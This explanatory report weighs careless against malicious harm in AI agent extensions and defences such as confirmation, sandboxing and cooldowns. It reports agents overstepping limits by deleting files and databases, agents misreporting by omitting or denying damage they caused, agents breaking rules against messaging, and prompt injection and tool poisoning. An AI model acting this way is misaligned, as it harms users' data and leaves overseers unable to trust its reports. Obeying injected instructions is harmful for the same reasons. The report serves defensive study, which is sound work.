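Among the 207 confirmed harms and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the reports described damage that the user could not fully undo. The agent carried on as though nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports that recorded its reaction. Many of the mistakes were simple. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", a symbol that also stands for the user's home folder, and wiped the home folder instead.

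Zhong and colleagues assigned causes to all 290 reports, and one report could have several:

| Contributing cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The host's safeguards failed or didn't fit the task | 218 |
| The model made a mistake or followed the wrong instructions | 168 |
| The user approved actions automatically or without enough information | 105 |
| Prompt injection (included in the model's 168) | 21 |

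The host appears most often partly because the totals include all 83 weaknesses as well as cases of harm. A user who finds a gap in an agent's permission system may report it before anything goes wrong.

Prompt injection played a part in only 7% of the reports, which fits ROGUE-AI's finding that it has caused little known harm. But the reports may understate its role, because 205 of the 290 came from GitHub pages where users describe software faults. People post there when their files vanish, but they can't report that an attacker copied their keys if they never noticed.

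The study doesn't sort its cases by whether an extension was to blame. In one case, an agent installing an MCP server corrupted and then deleted a settings file, losing the access tokens and configuration for every server the user had already set up. A count of incidents that mention MCP servers would include this one, even though the damage came from the agent's handling of the file.

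## Working out which cause weighs more

The store records and incident catalogues measure different things, so adding them up would not show whether carelessness or malice does more harm. A simple formula shows which figures are missing and how large they would have to be to change the answer.

### The loss formula

For either cause, over a given period:

expected loss = components × installs per component × conversion rate × loss per harm

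The conversion rate is the share of installs that lead to actual harm. For the hostile skills in the invented store, the formula gives 50 × 20 × 1/10 × $5,000 = $500,000.

Comparing the two causes takes only the ratio between them for each factor. The store had 30 times as many careless skills as hostile ones, and each careless skill had about 33 times as many installs. But each of those installs was a thousandth as likely to cause harm, and each harm did a tenth as much damage. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 0.1, so the careless skills did about a tenth as much damage as the hostile ones. Someone who knows three of the ratios can calculate the value of the fourth at which the two causes would do equal damage. This is useful because researchers rarely know how often installs lead to harm.

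Multiplying averages can mislead if the most-installed components are unusually safe or unusually dangerous. Suppose one flawed skill has a million installs and never harms anyone, while another has 1,000 installs and harms one user in ten. The true number of harms is 100, but multiplying the averages (2 skills × 500,500 installs × 5%) gives 50,050. Calculating the loss for each component and adding up the results is safer.

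*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions*, a 2015 study of the Chrome Web Store, shows how unevenly reach can be distributed among malicious extensions. The researchers detected 9,523 of them and removed half within 25 minutes of their creation. The fewer than 100 that escaped immediate detection reached over 50 million users, an average of more than half a million each.

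### The ecosystems side by side

Each row of this table uses the same kind of unit for both causes.

| Ecosystem | Malice | Carelessness | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm packages | 19 | More than 30 | Organisations harmed in one case each (axios hijack, React2Shell) |
| Chrome Web Store | 280 million | 2.9 million | Users of known malicious or vulnerable extensions |
| Android apps | 0.6% | 8% | Share of apps that were unwanted (2019) or might accept a false certificate (2012) |
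| skills.rest and SkillsMP | 0.16% | 26.1% | Share of skills that researchers confirmed as malicious or flagged as risky |
| MCP servers | About 300 | About 1,000 | Organisations exposed in one case each (postmark-mcp, Asana) |
| Agent incidents in ROGUE-AI | 10 | 62 | Realised harms with or without an attacker |
| All records in the Agent Incident Registry | 92 | 87 | Realised harms from attacks or without an attacker |

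Carelessness leads in five of the seven rows, but that is weak evidence that it does more damage, because the rows measure different things and none gives the money lost. The Android and skill rows count components, the Chrome and MCP rows count exposure, and the other three count actual harm. Malik's verified total of $16.8 million came from attacks, and the records contain no comparable total for mistakes.

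Some cells could also move. A catalogue of attacks, for example, would put the organisations breached through React2Shell in the malice column.

### Break-even for Chrome extensions

Malicious extensions have 280 million users and vulnerable ones have 2.9 million, a ratio of about 97 to 1. If each harm is equally severe, vulnerable extensions would have to harm each user about 97 times as often as malicious ones for the totals to match.

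If malicious extensions harm more than about 1% of their users, vulnerable extensions would do less total harm even if they harmed every one of theirs. Malware that records browsing or reroutes searches affects nearly everyone who runs it, so its rate is far above 1% if lost privacy counts as harm. If only stolen money counts, the rate could be much lower.

The ratio of 97 malware users to every user of a vulnerable extension also doesn't account for how long people were exposed. The vulnerable versions that Hsu and colleagues studied stayed in the store more than three times as long as malware did on average, and multiplying users by days reduces the ratio to about 29. This adjustment is rough because both averages count every extension equally, however many users it has.

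The choice of which extensions count as careless matters more. Including the almost 500 million users of extensions with vulnerable libraries would lower the break-even rate from 97 times the malicious rate to about 0.56 times, although the true conversion rate of those extensions could be close to zero.

A few very popular extensions also account for much of the malware total. Malicious extensions had more users on average, but vulnerable extensions had the highest median of any group that Hsu and colleagues compared, at 140 users.

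### Break-even for agent skills

Published counts of skills are higher for carelessness than for malice. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) flagged 26.1% of 31,132 skills as risky, and a study with several of the same authors confirmed 0.16% of 98,380 skills as malicious. The flagged share is about 160 times as large. If both kinds average the same number of installs per skill and the same loss per incident, flagged skills would do as much total harm as malicious ones even if each caused harm only about 1/160 as often.

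A rate of 1/160 may be hard to reach. Agents in ROGUE-AI did harm in 49% to 73% of sessions involving a malicious component. If half of all installs of malicious skills end in harm, flagged skills break even at about one harmful install in 330. In the first days of React2Shell, attackers breached roughly one organisation per 2,600 vulnerable addresses, even though anyone on the internet could exploit the flaw without a password. Flagged skills would have to do harm about eight times as often to break even. The early React2Shell count surely missed some victims, and careless skills can also do damage without an attacker, but the comparison suggests that a large number of flags does not by itself make carelessness the larger source of harm.

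A flag also doesn't prove that a skill is flawed, because the scanner could not tell attacks from mistakes or harmless features. One of the patterns it flagged was importing a package without specifying its version. The scanner flagged 67.4% of skills for security testing, many of which need dangerous functions to do their job. When the researchers checked the scanner against skills they had labelled by hand, 86.7% of its flags were correct, but a flag counted as correct if the pattern was present, whether or not an attacker could use it.

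The samples differ too. Both came from skills.rest and SkillsMP, but the researchers collected the flagged sample in December 2025 and removed duplicates, and collected the other in January 2026. Exposure may also differ, because skills with merely risky patterns probably stay available for longer than malicious ones. According to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the stores removed all 157 malicious skills after the researchers reported them.

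Other estimates of the malicious share change the result far more. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills from seven registries, and the researchers confirmed 400 of those 620 by hand. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco as saying the ClawHavoc campaign planted over 800 skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the store.

| Malicious share | Where the share comes from | Break-even rate for the 26.1% of flagged skills |
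|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | Confirmed skills on skills.rest and SkillsMP | 1/160 |
| 0.27% | Confirmed skills in seven registries | About 1/100 |
| 5.2% | Skills in the flagged sample with patterns that strongly suggest malice | 1/5 |
| 20% | ClawHavoc skills in ClawHub, early 2026 | About 3/4 |

Even the 20% figure depends on the date of the count. By mid-February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills in ClawHub, about 8% of the store's more than 10,700 skills.

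Measuring both causes in one sample would be better. *Agent Skills in the Wild* cites early research on MCP servers that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning (hidden hostile instructions in a tool's description) in 5.5%. Assuming equal installs and equal losses per incident, the two causes would do the same total harm if a vulnerable server did harm about three-quarters as often as a poisoned one. These figures still count servers rather than people harmed.

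### Sharing the blame when both causes are needed

The formula treats carelessness and malice as separate, but many harms need both. Suppose an extension ecosystem suffers 100 units of harm in a year. These numbers are invented:

- 20 units come from planted components.
- 30 come from hijacked components.
- 25 come from exploited flaws.
- 25 happen without an attacker.

This comparison assumes that every hijack depended on somebody's carelessness, such as an author leaving a permanent token on a shared machine. Removing all malice would prevent the planted, hijacked and exploited cases, which account for 75 units of harm. Removing all carelessness would prevent the hijacks, the exploited flaws and the harm without an attacker, which account for 80. The two figures add up to 155 because both include the 55 units of joint harm.

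The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, gives shares that add up to 100. It averages the harm prevented by removing each cause over every possible order of removal. Removing malice first prevents 75 units, and removing it after carelessness prevents the remaining 20, for an average of 47.5. For carelessness, the average of 80 and 25 is 52.5. With two causes, this is the same as splitting the joint harm equally between them.

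| Calculation | Malice | Carelessness | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented by removing this cause alone | 75 | 80 | Estimating the most that work against one cause could achieve |
| Harm left after removing the other cause | 20 | 25 | Planning for what would remain if work against the other cause succeeded |
| Equal split of the joint harm | 47.5 | 52.5 | Reporting shares that must add up to the total, or dividing a bill |

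The equal split is a poor guide to a defence budget, because a defence that stops a hijack prevents all of its harm, not half. A budget should depend on how much harm each measure would prevent for its cost. Measures also overlap, because once one is in place, the other has fewer joint harms left to prevent. Halving malice would prevent 37.5 units of harm and halving carelessness would prevent 40, but doing both would prevent about 64, not 77.5, if the two measures worked independently.

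The split also depends on what counts as careless. Suppose reasonable precautions would not have stopped the attacks behind 10 of the 30 hijacked units. Those 10 then belong to malice alone, and the shares become 52.5 for malice and 47.5 for carelessness. Reclassifying a tenth of the harm reverses the ranking, so no important decision should depend on a split this close.

### Testing "mostly carelessness"

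The best evidence that carelessness causes more harm than malice comes from agents at work. In ROGUE-AI, 62 of the 72 real harms had no attacker. Incidents without an attacker have also grown much faster than attacks. A careless bug at Asana exposed about three times as many organisations as researchers estimate the hostile postmark-mcp package did.

This evidence is less informative about extension authors, because most of the accidents involved an agent using a sound tool badly. The catalogue also understates malice, since it leaves out harm that happens before an agent makes a choice. At most eight of its real harms came from malicious components, so careless extensions would be the more common cause in the catalogue if careless tools contributed to nine of the 62 accidents, or about one in seven.

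### Testing "mostly malice"

The best evidence that malice weighs more comes from user exposure and financial losses. Malicious Chrome extensions had 97 times as many known users as vulnerable ones, and attackers caused the verified losses from supply-chain incidents. The full Agent Incident Registry contains slightly more realised harm from attacks than from accidents, and the gap would probably widen if the registry counted victims instead of campaigns.

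Counting malicious components exaggerates the number of attackers. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607, or 86.3%, told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. The researchers concluded that the collection reflected a few large campaigns. Nobody knows how many users those campaigns harmed, so the share of malicious skills in the store doesn't show how much damage they did.

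The Chrome figure has the opposite weakness, because a more thorough search for flaws would raise the count of 2.9 million users of vulnerable extensions by an unknown amount.

The two claims can also both be true. In the invented ecosystem, 75% of harm requires malice and 80% requires carelessness, so most harm involves an attacker and most also involves a mistake. Neither fact shows which problem is easier to reduce. For harm that extensions themselves do, the recorded losses come more from malice than from carelessness. For harm that agents do while working with sound tools, the recorded incidents come more from carelessness.

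### Attackers adapt to defences

Any ratio between the two causes applies only to a particular period. Attackers look for methods that still work and are profitable, so a defence that blocks one method may shift the harm to another. After npm revoked its permanent tokens in December 2025, attackers turned to maintainers' accounts and automated build systems.

Google reviews a Chrome extension more closely if it asks for access to every website. Hsu and colleagues found that honest extensions commonly asked for this access, while malicious ones tended to list many individual Google addresses instead. All the extensions in one group of 1,130 that were removed had long lists of these addresses. Hsu and colleagues suggest that malicious developers may have adapted in this way to avoid the closer review.

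*MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three agent skill registries that scan skills or claim to check them. Wang and colleagues tested defences against rephrased attacks and found that checking the text of an action was weaker than asking the user to confirm it or tracking where data goes, because some rephrased attacks still did harm.

Attackers adapt only as much as they need to. Many suspect Chrome extensions closely resembled ones that Google had already removed, and Moreno and colleagues found that antivirus programs recognised only 1% of the extensions the store had labelled malware. Attackers could therefore often reuse old code. If Google began comparing new submissions with removed ones, it would remove more extensions at first, but the gain would shrink once attackers started varying their code.

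Profit also affects whom attackers target and how much each victim loses. The 2015 Chrome study found that malicious extensions made money mainly from web traffic and tracking users. An agent that holds cloud keys or a cryptocurrency wallet offers more to steal. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the security company's 2025 investigations, describes criminal groups deliberately preventing victims from recovering their systems. This raises the loss from each attack even if the number of attacks stays the same.

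Mistakes don't adapt in this way. Once a rounding error in the calculator skill is fixed, nobody looks for another way to cause the same harm. In ROGUE-AI, 23 replications that did not reproduce the harm with five current models did so with older or weaker models, without any changes. One was the mistaken $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer. Wang and colleagues conclude that current models no longer make these mistakes. A successful fix for carelessness can therefore last longer than a block against one kind of attack. But new users and products keep introducing mistakes, so total harm can rise even as each product becomes safer.

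### AI shortens the time from flaw to exploit

AI most directly affects the exploitation of flaws, because it helps attackers turn a published mistake into a working attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly people find and exploit vulnerabilities, and which types they find.

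*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes an attack that began on 31 August 2026. One person directed a few hundred AI agents at print-management software used in schools and offices. The agents wrote exploits for two bugs that had become public four days earlier and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The security firm GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries. The agents used a cheap model whose weights anyone can download, so keeping the strongest models private would not have prevented the attack.

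Attackers sometimes don't need a published description of a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source developer whose agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the bug, before the fix was public. Open-source projects often discuss a flaw privately until a fix is ready, and a leaked hint may now be enough to defeat that precaution.

Broader measurements point the same way, with varying reliability:

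| Measurement | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Median days from disclosure to first exploit, Zero Day Clock | 771 (2018) | 0 (2025–2026) |
| Median days from publication to the US government's list of exploited flaws, Rapid7 | 8.5 | 5 (2025) |
| Mean days from publication to that list, Rapid7 | 61 | 28.5 (2025) |
| Serious new flaws with confirmed exploitation, Rapid7 | 71 (2024) | 146 (2025) |

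*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces the Zero Day Clock figures from a July 2026 snapshot of 3,549 vulnerabilities, and says the data do not prove that AI caused the fall. The clock also combines sources that date different events. ExploitDB, for example, publishes attack code, while the US government's list records flaws that attackers have used. Recent flaws have had less time for a late exploit to appear, which may also pull the latest medians down.

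Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports that attackers exploited 0.8% of newly disclosed flaws in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. The true rise is probably smaller, because Rapid7 counted only seven exploited flaws for 2022, whereas the researchers Charrier and Weiner tracked 138 exploited flaws that became public in 2023. The times in the table, from Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, are based on when the government listed a flaw, which can be well after the first attack.

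Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined what conclusions such dates can support. They work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre and collected 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. For 2,401 of these, the earliest date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and 1,041 dates fell on days when someone added a large backlog. In their first measurement, which they later corrected, 40% of the supposed exploitation dates were the dates on which somebody published an exploit. Among the flaws whose recorded exploitation came after disclosure, the median gap was 298 days. That figure covers many years and mostly reflects when catalogues listed the flaws, so it does not contradict the recent fall to zero.

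The fall in exploit times is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Even if exploits take several days to appear, that is much less than the 43 days that Verizon found organisations typically take to finish fixing a known exploited flaw. Faster exploits therefore raise the share of careless components that lead to harm, because more attacks arrive before the fix.

More exploited flaws may hardly change the shares of blame. If harm from exploited flaws in the invented ecosystem doubled from 25 units to 50, total harm would rise from 100 to 125. Splitting those 50 units equally between the two causes would assign 60 units in total to malice and 65 to carelessness, or 48% and 52%, almost the same shares as before. But removing either cause would then prevent 25 more units of harm.

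## Setting the threat model and choosing defences

A threat model describes what a defender wants to protect, what could harm it, and which of those dangers the defences should address. Many cover only carelessness or only malice. Google designed Chrome's extension limits for honest developers who write flawed code. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a hostile person controls one or more MCP servers and that the agent behaves as intended. Neither model covers the DataTalks.Club deletion, in which the tools worked correctly and nobody was hostile.

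### Listing what the agent can reach

A threat model that covers both causes can start from assets, the things that the owner could lose:

1. List every file, account, key and sum of money that the agent can reach, including those that none of its tasks need.
2. For each asset, write down how a planted component, a hijacked component, an exploited flaw and a mistake with no attacker could harm it.
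3. Note which access each harm depends on, and how the owner would notice and recover.
4. Take away access that no task needs, and choose defences for the harms that remain.

Consider a four-person bookkeeping firm whose agent has the calculator skill and MCP servers for email, payments and a client database. Its list might look like this:

| Asset | Planted component | Hijacked component | Exploited flaw | Harm without an attacker |
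|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | A new skill uploads them | An update makes the calculator upload them | A command in a spreadsheet cell makes the calculator send them | The agent overwrites the folder |
| Email account | The mail server copies every message to its author | A thief adds the copying in an update | Text in one email gets the agent to forward others | The agent deletes mail it should only have sorted |
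| Payment account | A skill swaps in its author's bank details | A thief adds the swap in an update | Text hidden in an invoice gets the agent to pay a stranger | A tool omits the unit, and the agent pays too much |
| Client database | The database server copies the records | An update starts the copying | Hostile text in a record makes the server run a command | The agent deletes the live copy instead of the test copy |

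The causes differ from row to row, but the access is mostly the same. If the agent's database account can only read, neither a hostile server nor a confused agent can delete records through it. The firm can therefore remove unnecessary access before it knows which cause is more likely.

### Which OWASP entries need an attacker

Many teams start from a published list instead. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, released one for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, say that hundreds of experts contributed. Kumar and colleagues later matched the Agent Incident Registry to the ten entries and wrote down the minimum evidence for each. Their rules, which are one reading of OWASP's list, indicate which entries need an attacker:

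| Entry | Minimum evidence | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal hijack | An attacker's text redirects the agent | Yes |
| 2. Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its privileges | No |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Abuse of credentials, identity or inherited privileges | Usually |
| 4. Supply chain | A hostile, compromised or altered component | Yes |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Code runs where it should not have been able to | No |
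| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored text affects later behaviour | Usually |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | Someone injects, fakes, intercepts or alters a message | Yes |
| 8. Cascading failures | A fault spreads beyond its origin | No |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A person acts on wrong or deceptive output | No |
| 10. Rogue agents | The agent behaves harmfully outside its intended role | No |

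Three entries require an attacker, five do not, and the other two could also describe accidents, such as an agent that saves a false note and relies on it later. According to SC Media, OWASP describes cascading failures as an initial defect that grows into system-wide damage, and that defect can be an honest mistake.

The list is therefore broader than a catalogue of attacks, but it has a gap for extensions. Under Kumar's rules, the supply-chain entry covers only components that are hostile or have been tampered with, such as a planted or hijacked calculator. A calculator that runs any text as code falls under unexpected code execution, and one that rounds amounts is covered only if someone acts on the wrong total. A team that checks its skills against the supply-chain entry alone would miss flaws caused by carelessness.

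The announcement's examples also lean towards attacks. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name incidents for six of the entries, and only the Replit deletion involved no attack or exploit.

### Testing agents without an attacker

Tests of agents have a larger gap than the list. InjecAgent, a widely used set, combines 17 tools that a user might call with 62 attacks to make 1,054 tests, each of which places an attacker's instruction in the text that a tool returns. It tests none of the registry's 92 failures without an adversary, so an agent with a perfect score could still delete the client database. It also has no planted or hijacked components. Of the four cases, it covers only exploited flaws, and only those that attackers reach through prompt injection.

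Kumar and colleagues suggest filling the gap with tests that vary the workload, system state, permissions and recovery options and contain no hostile text. The bookkeeping firm could test its agent with two similarly named databases, or with a backup that has silently failed. Several newer test sets do something similar. Wang and colleagues have also released their ROGUE-AI replications as a test set, which costs between $0.54 and $47 to run in full on one model.

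Whoever runs such a test should inspect the files and records afterwards instead of asking the agent. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions in ROGUE-AI, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the damage in its final message.

### Defences that look for hostility

Scanning searches a release for hostile code or instructions, publisher checks establish who released it, and removal withdraws components found to be malicious. These defences cover planted and hijacked components but not honest mistakes. Stores do most of the work, but users sometimes have to investigate false alarms.

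Package registries remove hostile packages quickly, but still too late for many users. In March 2026, an attack on Trivy, a tool for finding vulnerabilities, exposed a token that let attackers publish hostile versions of LiteLLM and of Telnyx, a package for phone services. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the malware collected credentials and files during installation. PyPI quarantined the LiteLLM versions after 2 hours 32 minutes and the Telnyx versions after 3 hours 42 minutes, according to a summary by the security firm lilMONSTER. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded them more than 119,000 times.

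Akamai reports that Telnyx then switched to trusted publishing, so it no longer relies on a stored token that a thief could steal. But trusted publishing did not prevent the TanStack and Red Hat hijacks, and hijacks also continued after npm revoked its permanent tokens. Nobody has measured how many hijacks these changes prevented, so the continuing attacks don't show that the changes failed.

Since July 2026, PyPI has also refused new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI post that Willison quotes. This prevents someone with a stolen publishing token from adding a hostile file to an old version that users have trusted for years. PyPI made the change before anyone was known to have used this method.

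Checks on agent skills are weaker. Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that harmless test skills have passed marketplace scanners. A review also covers only what exists at the time. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm SafeDep in which a skill's script downloaded the current version of a package each time it ran. If the package later became malicious, the skill would too, without any change to its own files.

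The remedy is pinning, or naming the exact version to install, usually in a lockfile that records the version of every package. Pinning takes an honest author almost no effort, but a hostile author has no reason to do it, so stores or hosts would have to refuse skills that download unpinned code.

### Defences that remove flaws

Code analysis finds dangerous mistakes, safe defaults make the easiest choice harmless, and updates deliver fixes to users. These defences address flaws that attackers exploit and some harm that involves no attacker. They do little against components that attackers plant, and an update can itself deliver a hijacked version.

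Analysis takes developers' time and produces false alarms, and the older MCP scanners that Sun and colleagues tested missed most of the flawed servers. Safe defaults can break software that relied on the unsafe ones. Such defaults work best when one change protects everybody. For example, PyPI found that the installer uv unpacked some specially built archives differently from other installers, so a security tool and a user could see different files. PyPI now rejects such archives. It has no evidence that anyone exploited the difference there, so the change may not have prevented any damage.

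Fixes take effect more slowly when each user has to install them. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that nearly a quarter of packages still relied on vulnerable or outdated versions, and concluded that long exposure came mainly from slow adoption of fixes, not slow publication. A store that only presses authors to fix flaws would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

### Defences that limit damage

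Least privilege, sandboxing and network limits restrict what a component can do, confirmation makes the agent wait until a person approves an action, and backups make some damage reversible. These defences can work regardless of who or what caused the harm.

AgentBound restricts the permissions of MCP servers, much as Android does for apps. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user turns each kind into a specific permission, such as read-only access to one folder or connections to one website. AgentBound then runs the server in a container with only those permissions. The server's code needs no changes.

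Specific permissions matter because most servers need the same general permissions that stealing data requires. Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers and found that 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files. A rule that allowed both without restriction would let a hostile server upload any file it found.

Using models to write manifests for all 296 servers cost only $99.25, including a second run with a different list of permissions. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand, which took about 20 minutes per server, and 28 of the models' versions were identical to theirs. Most of the differences were permissions that the models had left out, which would stop a server from working but not expose the user.

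The published accuracy of 80.9% is less informative because it is based on verdicts from 21 developers, 17 of whom accepted their server's manifest. Another 71 never replied. The container adds a fraction of a second when a server starts and less than a millisecond to each operation.

The researchers then ran 14 malicious or flawed servers from two public collections. By their account, AgentBound stopped the attacks on eight, stopped part of one, and could not stop the other five. It blocked a maps server that secretly switched to a different internet address, because the container allowed connections only to Google's. It did not block a clock server whose description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments, because the payment tool had permission to make payments. It also did not stop attackers from using a flaw in a messaging server to alter database commands, because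 the server needed database access to work.

AgentBound would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp either, if the server sent its hidden copies through the same email service as the real messages. The researchers also wrote or checked the manifests and approved the permissions themselves, whereas an ordinary user may approve whatever a server's author requests, as Chrome and Android users often have.

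ROGUE-AI tested a wider range of defences, including on incidents without an attacker. The table combines the sessions of all five models. For the last column, the researchers changed the form of the harmful action to get around the defence.

| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or warning labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
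| Checks on tool calls, such as lists of allowed actions and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from and where it may go | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Each defence ran on a different set of replications, so small gaps between rows mean little. But the checks on tool calls became much less effective when an action took a slightly different form. One check blocked the paths that a website lists as off limits to automated visitors, but the agent fetched the same data from an unlisted path.

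Requiring user confirmation prevented all the harm, but the simulated user read every request and approved only what the task required. GPT-5.6-luna finished a smaller share of its tasks with confirmation (7 of 27, or 26%) than without any defence (94 of 234, or 40%), while the other four models finished a larger share.

Some defences need no attention from the user. In one replication, an MCP tool's description changed after the user had approved it. When the host recorded the approval under the tool's name, harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions. When the host instead stored a hash of the description, a short code that changes whenever the description does, and checked it at each call, no session ended in harm. This check covers hijacked servers and planted ones that turn hostile later, but only if the change affects the description. It would not have stopped postmark-mcp, whose hostile line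 was in its code.

Written rules worked poorly in a replication of an incident where agents used a shared message board to seek help with impossible tasks. Although a rule forbade messaging other workers, 39 of 50 agents posted on the board. Wang and colleagues advise builders to make such services inaccessible to agents.

Warnings did better when they named both the hazard and its consequence, such as "the tests drop the production database". The researchers added one after every tool output in the replications that each model had failed most often. Without the warning, harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions. With it, harm occurred in 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in at most 62% of sessions for the other models. A note of equal length on another subject changed little. Someone has to know the hazard in advance to write such a warning, so it is most useful for tool authors. For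 example, the developer of a deletion tool knows what the tool deletes and can state it in the output.

Backups help whenever data disappears or changes, which includes the most common real harm in ROGUE-AI. They can't undo a leak or a payment. They also fail if the agent can reach them, as Grigorev discovered when one command deleted both his database and its backups. They require storage and an occasional test that the data can be restored.

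### Updating quickly or waiting

Installing an update immediately fixes known flaws sooner, but it can also install a hijacked version before anyone has noticed the hijack. Waiting gives others time to notice, but leaves known flaws unfixed for longer.

Past hijacks support a short wait before installing new releases. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff, who argued for waiting periods, examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had attack windows of less than a week. Datadog Security Labs calculates that a 12-hour wait would have avoided both the axios hijack and s1ngularity, an npm attack in which the hostile packages were available for about four hours. Where the removal time is known, the hijacked npm releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed were also removed within days.

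There are two main objections to waiting periods. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that some malicious packages stay quiet longer than any waiting period. Sonatype sells an alternative to waiting, but its point is true of flatmap-stream, which went unnoticed for weeks. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that attacks from a time when few people waited can't show what would happen if everyone did. If users discover most hijacks by falling victim to them, universal waiting would only delay the discovery. But researchers and scanners that inspect new releases don't depend on victims, and an outside researcher noticed the TanStack hijack. Attackers could still respond by delaying when their malicious code runs.

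Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, has offered a wait since July 2025, but few projects have adopted it. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had done so by the end of April 2026. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases with a known reason, and the most common wait was seven days.

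A seven-day wait would have been far too long for React2Shell, which attackers exploited within hours. Security fixes therefore need an exemption, but a tool can exempt only the updates it can identify as security fixes. According to *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026), a fix can be available before GitHub has reviewed the advisory that triggers alerts. That delay is usually shorter when a project's own maintainers publish the advisory on GitHub than when it arrives through the US government's vulnerability database.

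Advice on pinning versions also conflicts, for the same reason. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* recommends pinning so that code can't change after a review, while *Original Sin of npm* recommends accepting new minor versions so that fixes arrive. A team can get most of the benefit of both with a lockfile and a tool that proposes ordinary updates after a week and security fixes immediately, but somebody still has to accept the proposals. Tanaka and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which projects with automated update requests updated 1.6 times as often as others but merged only about a third of the requests.

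### How often to ask the user

Confirmation prompts involve a similar trade-off. Asking more often catches more dangerous actions but makes people less likely to read each request. Grigorev had turned off his agent's prompts before the DataTalks.Club deletion, and hasty or automatic approval contributed to many of the file problems that Zhong and colleagues studied.

Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and two of the requests are dangerous. A person who has approved 100 harmless requests will probably approve the next one. If the agent asks only before it deletes, pays or publishes something, it might ask five times a day, and the same two requests would stand out. Wang and colleagues recommend requiring approval for destructive commands and payments, and keeping credentials for live systems in an account the agent can't use. Everything else needs a limit that doesn't depend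 on anyone's attention, such as a container.

### Spending 30 hours

The bookkeeping firm has 30 hours to spend on protecting its agent, and doesn't know whether carelessness or malice is the larger danger. Suppose it expects 100 units of loss a year without defences. If most harm is careless, planted components cause 5 units, hijacked components 10, exploited flaws 25 and mistakes without an attacker 60. If most harm is malicious, planted components cause 30 units, hijacked components 35, exploited flaws 25 and mistakes without an attacker 10.

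The firm's estimates of what each defence would prevent are invented here, and another team should substitute its own:

| Defence | Hours | Planted | Hijacked | Exploited flaw | No attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile, seven-day wait, immediate security fixes | 2 | 20% | 70% | 20% | 0% |
| Confirmation for deletions, payments and publishing | 3 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Backups that the agent can't reach | 6 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
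| Separate accounts with limited access | 8 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Containers with network limits | 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Checking publishers and scanning new skills | 12 | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Reviewing the code of skills for flaws | 12 | 10% | 0% | 40% | 10% |

If most harm is careless, confirmation would prevent 0.5 + 1 + 5 + 24 = 30.5 units for three hours' work, or about 10 an hour, which is the best rate available. The firm would start there and then recalculate, because each defence leaves less harm for the next to prevent. Repeating this gives an order for each answer:

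| Order | Mostly careless | Mostly malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmation | Update rule |
| 2 | Update rule | Limited accounts |
| 3 | Backups | Confirmation |
| 4 | Limited accounts | Containers |
| 5 | Containers | Backups |
| 6 | Reviewing code | Checking publishers |

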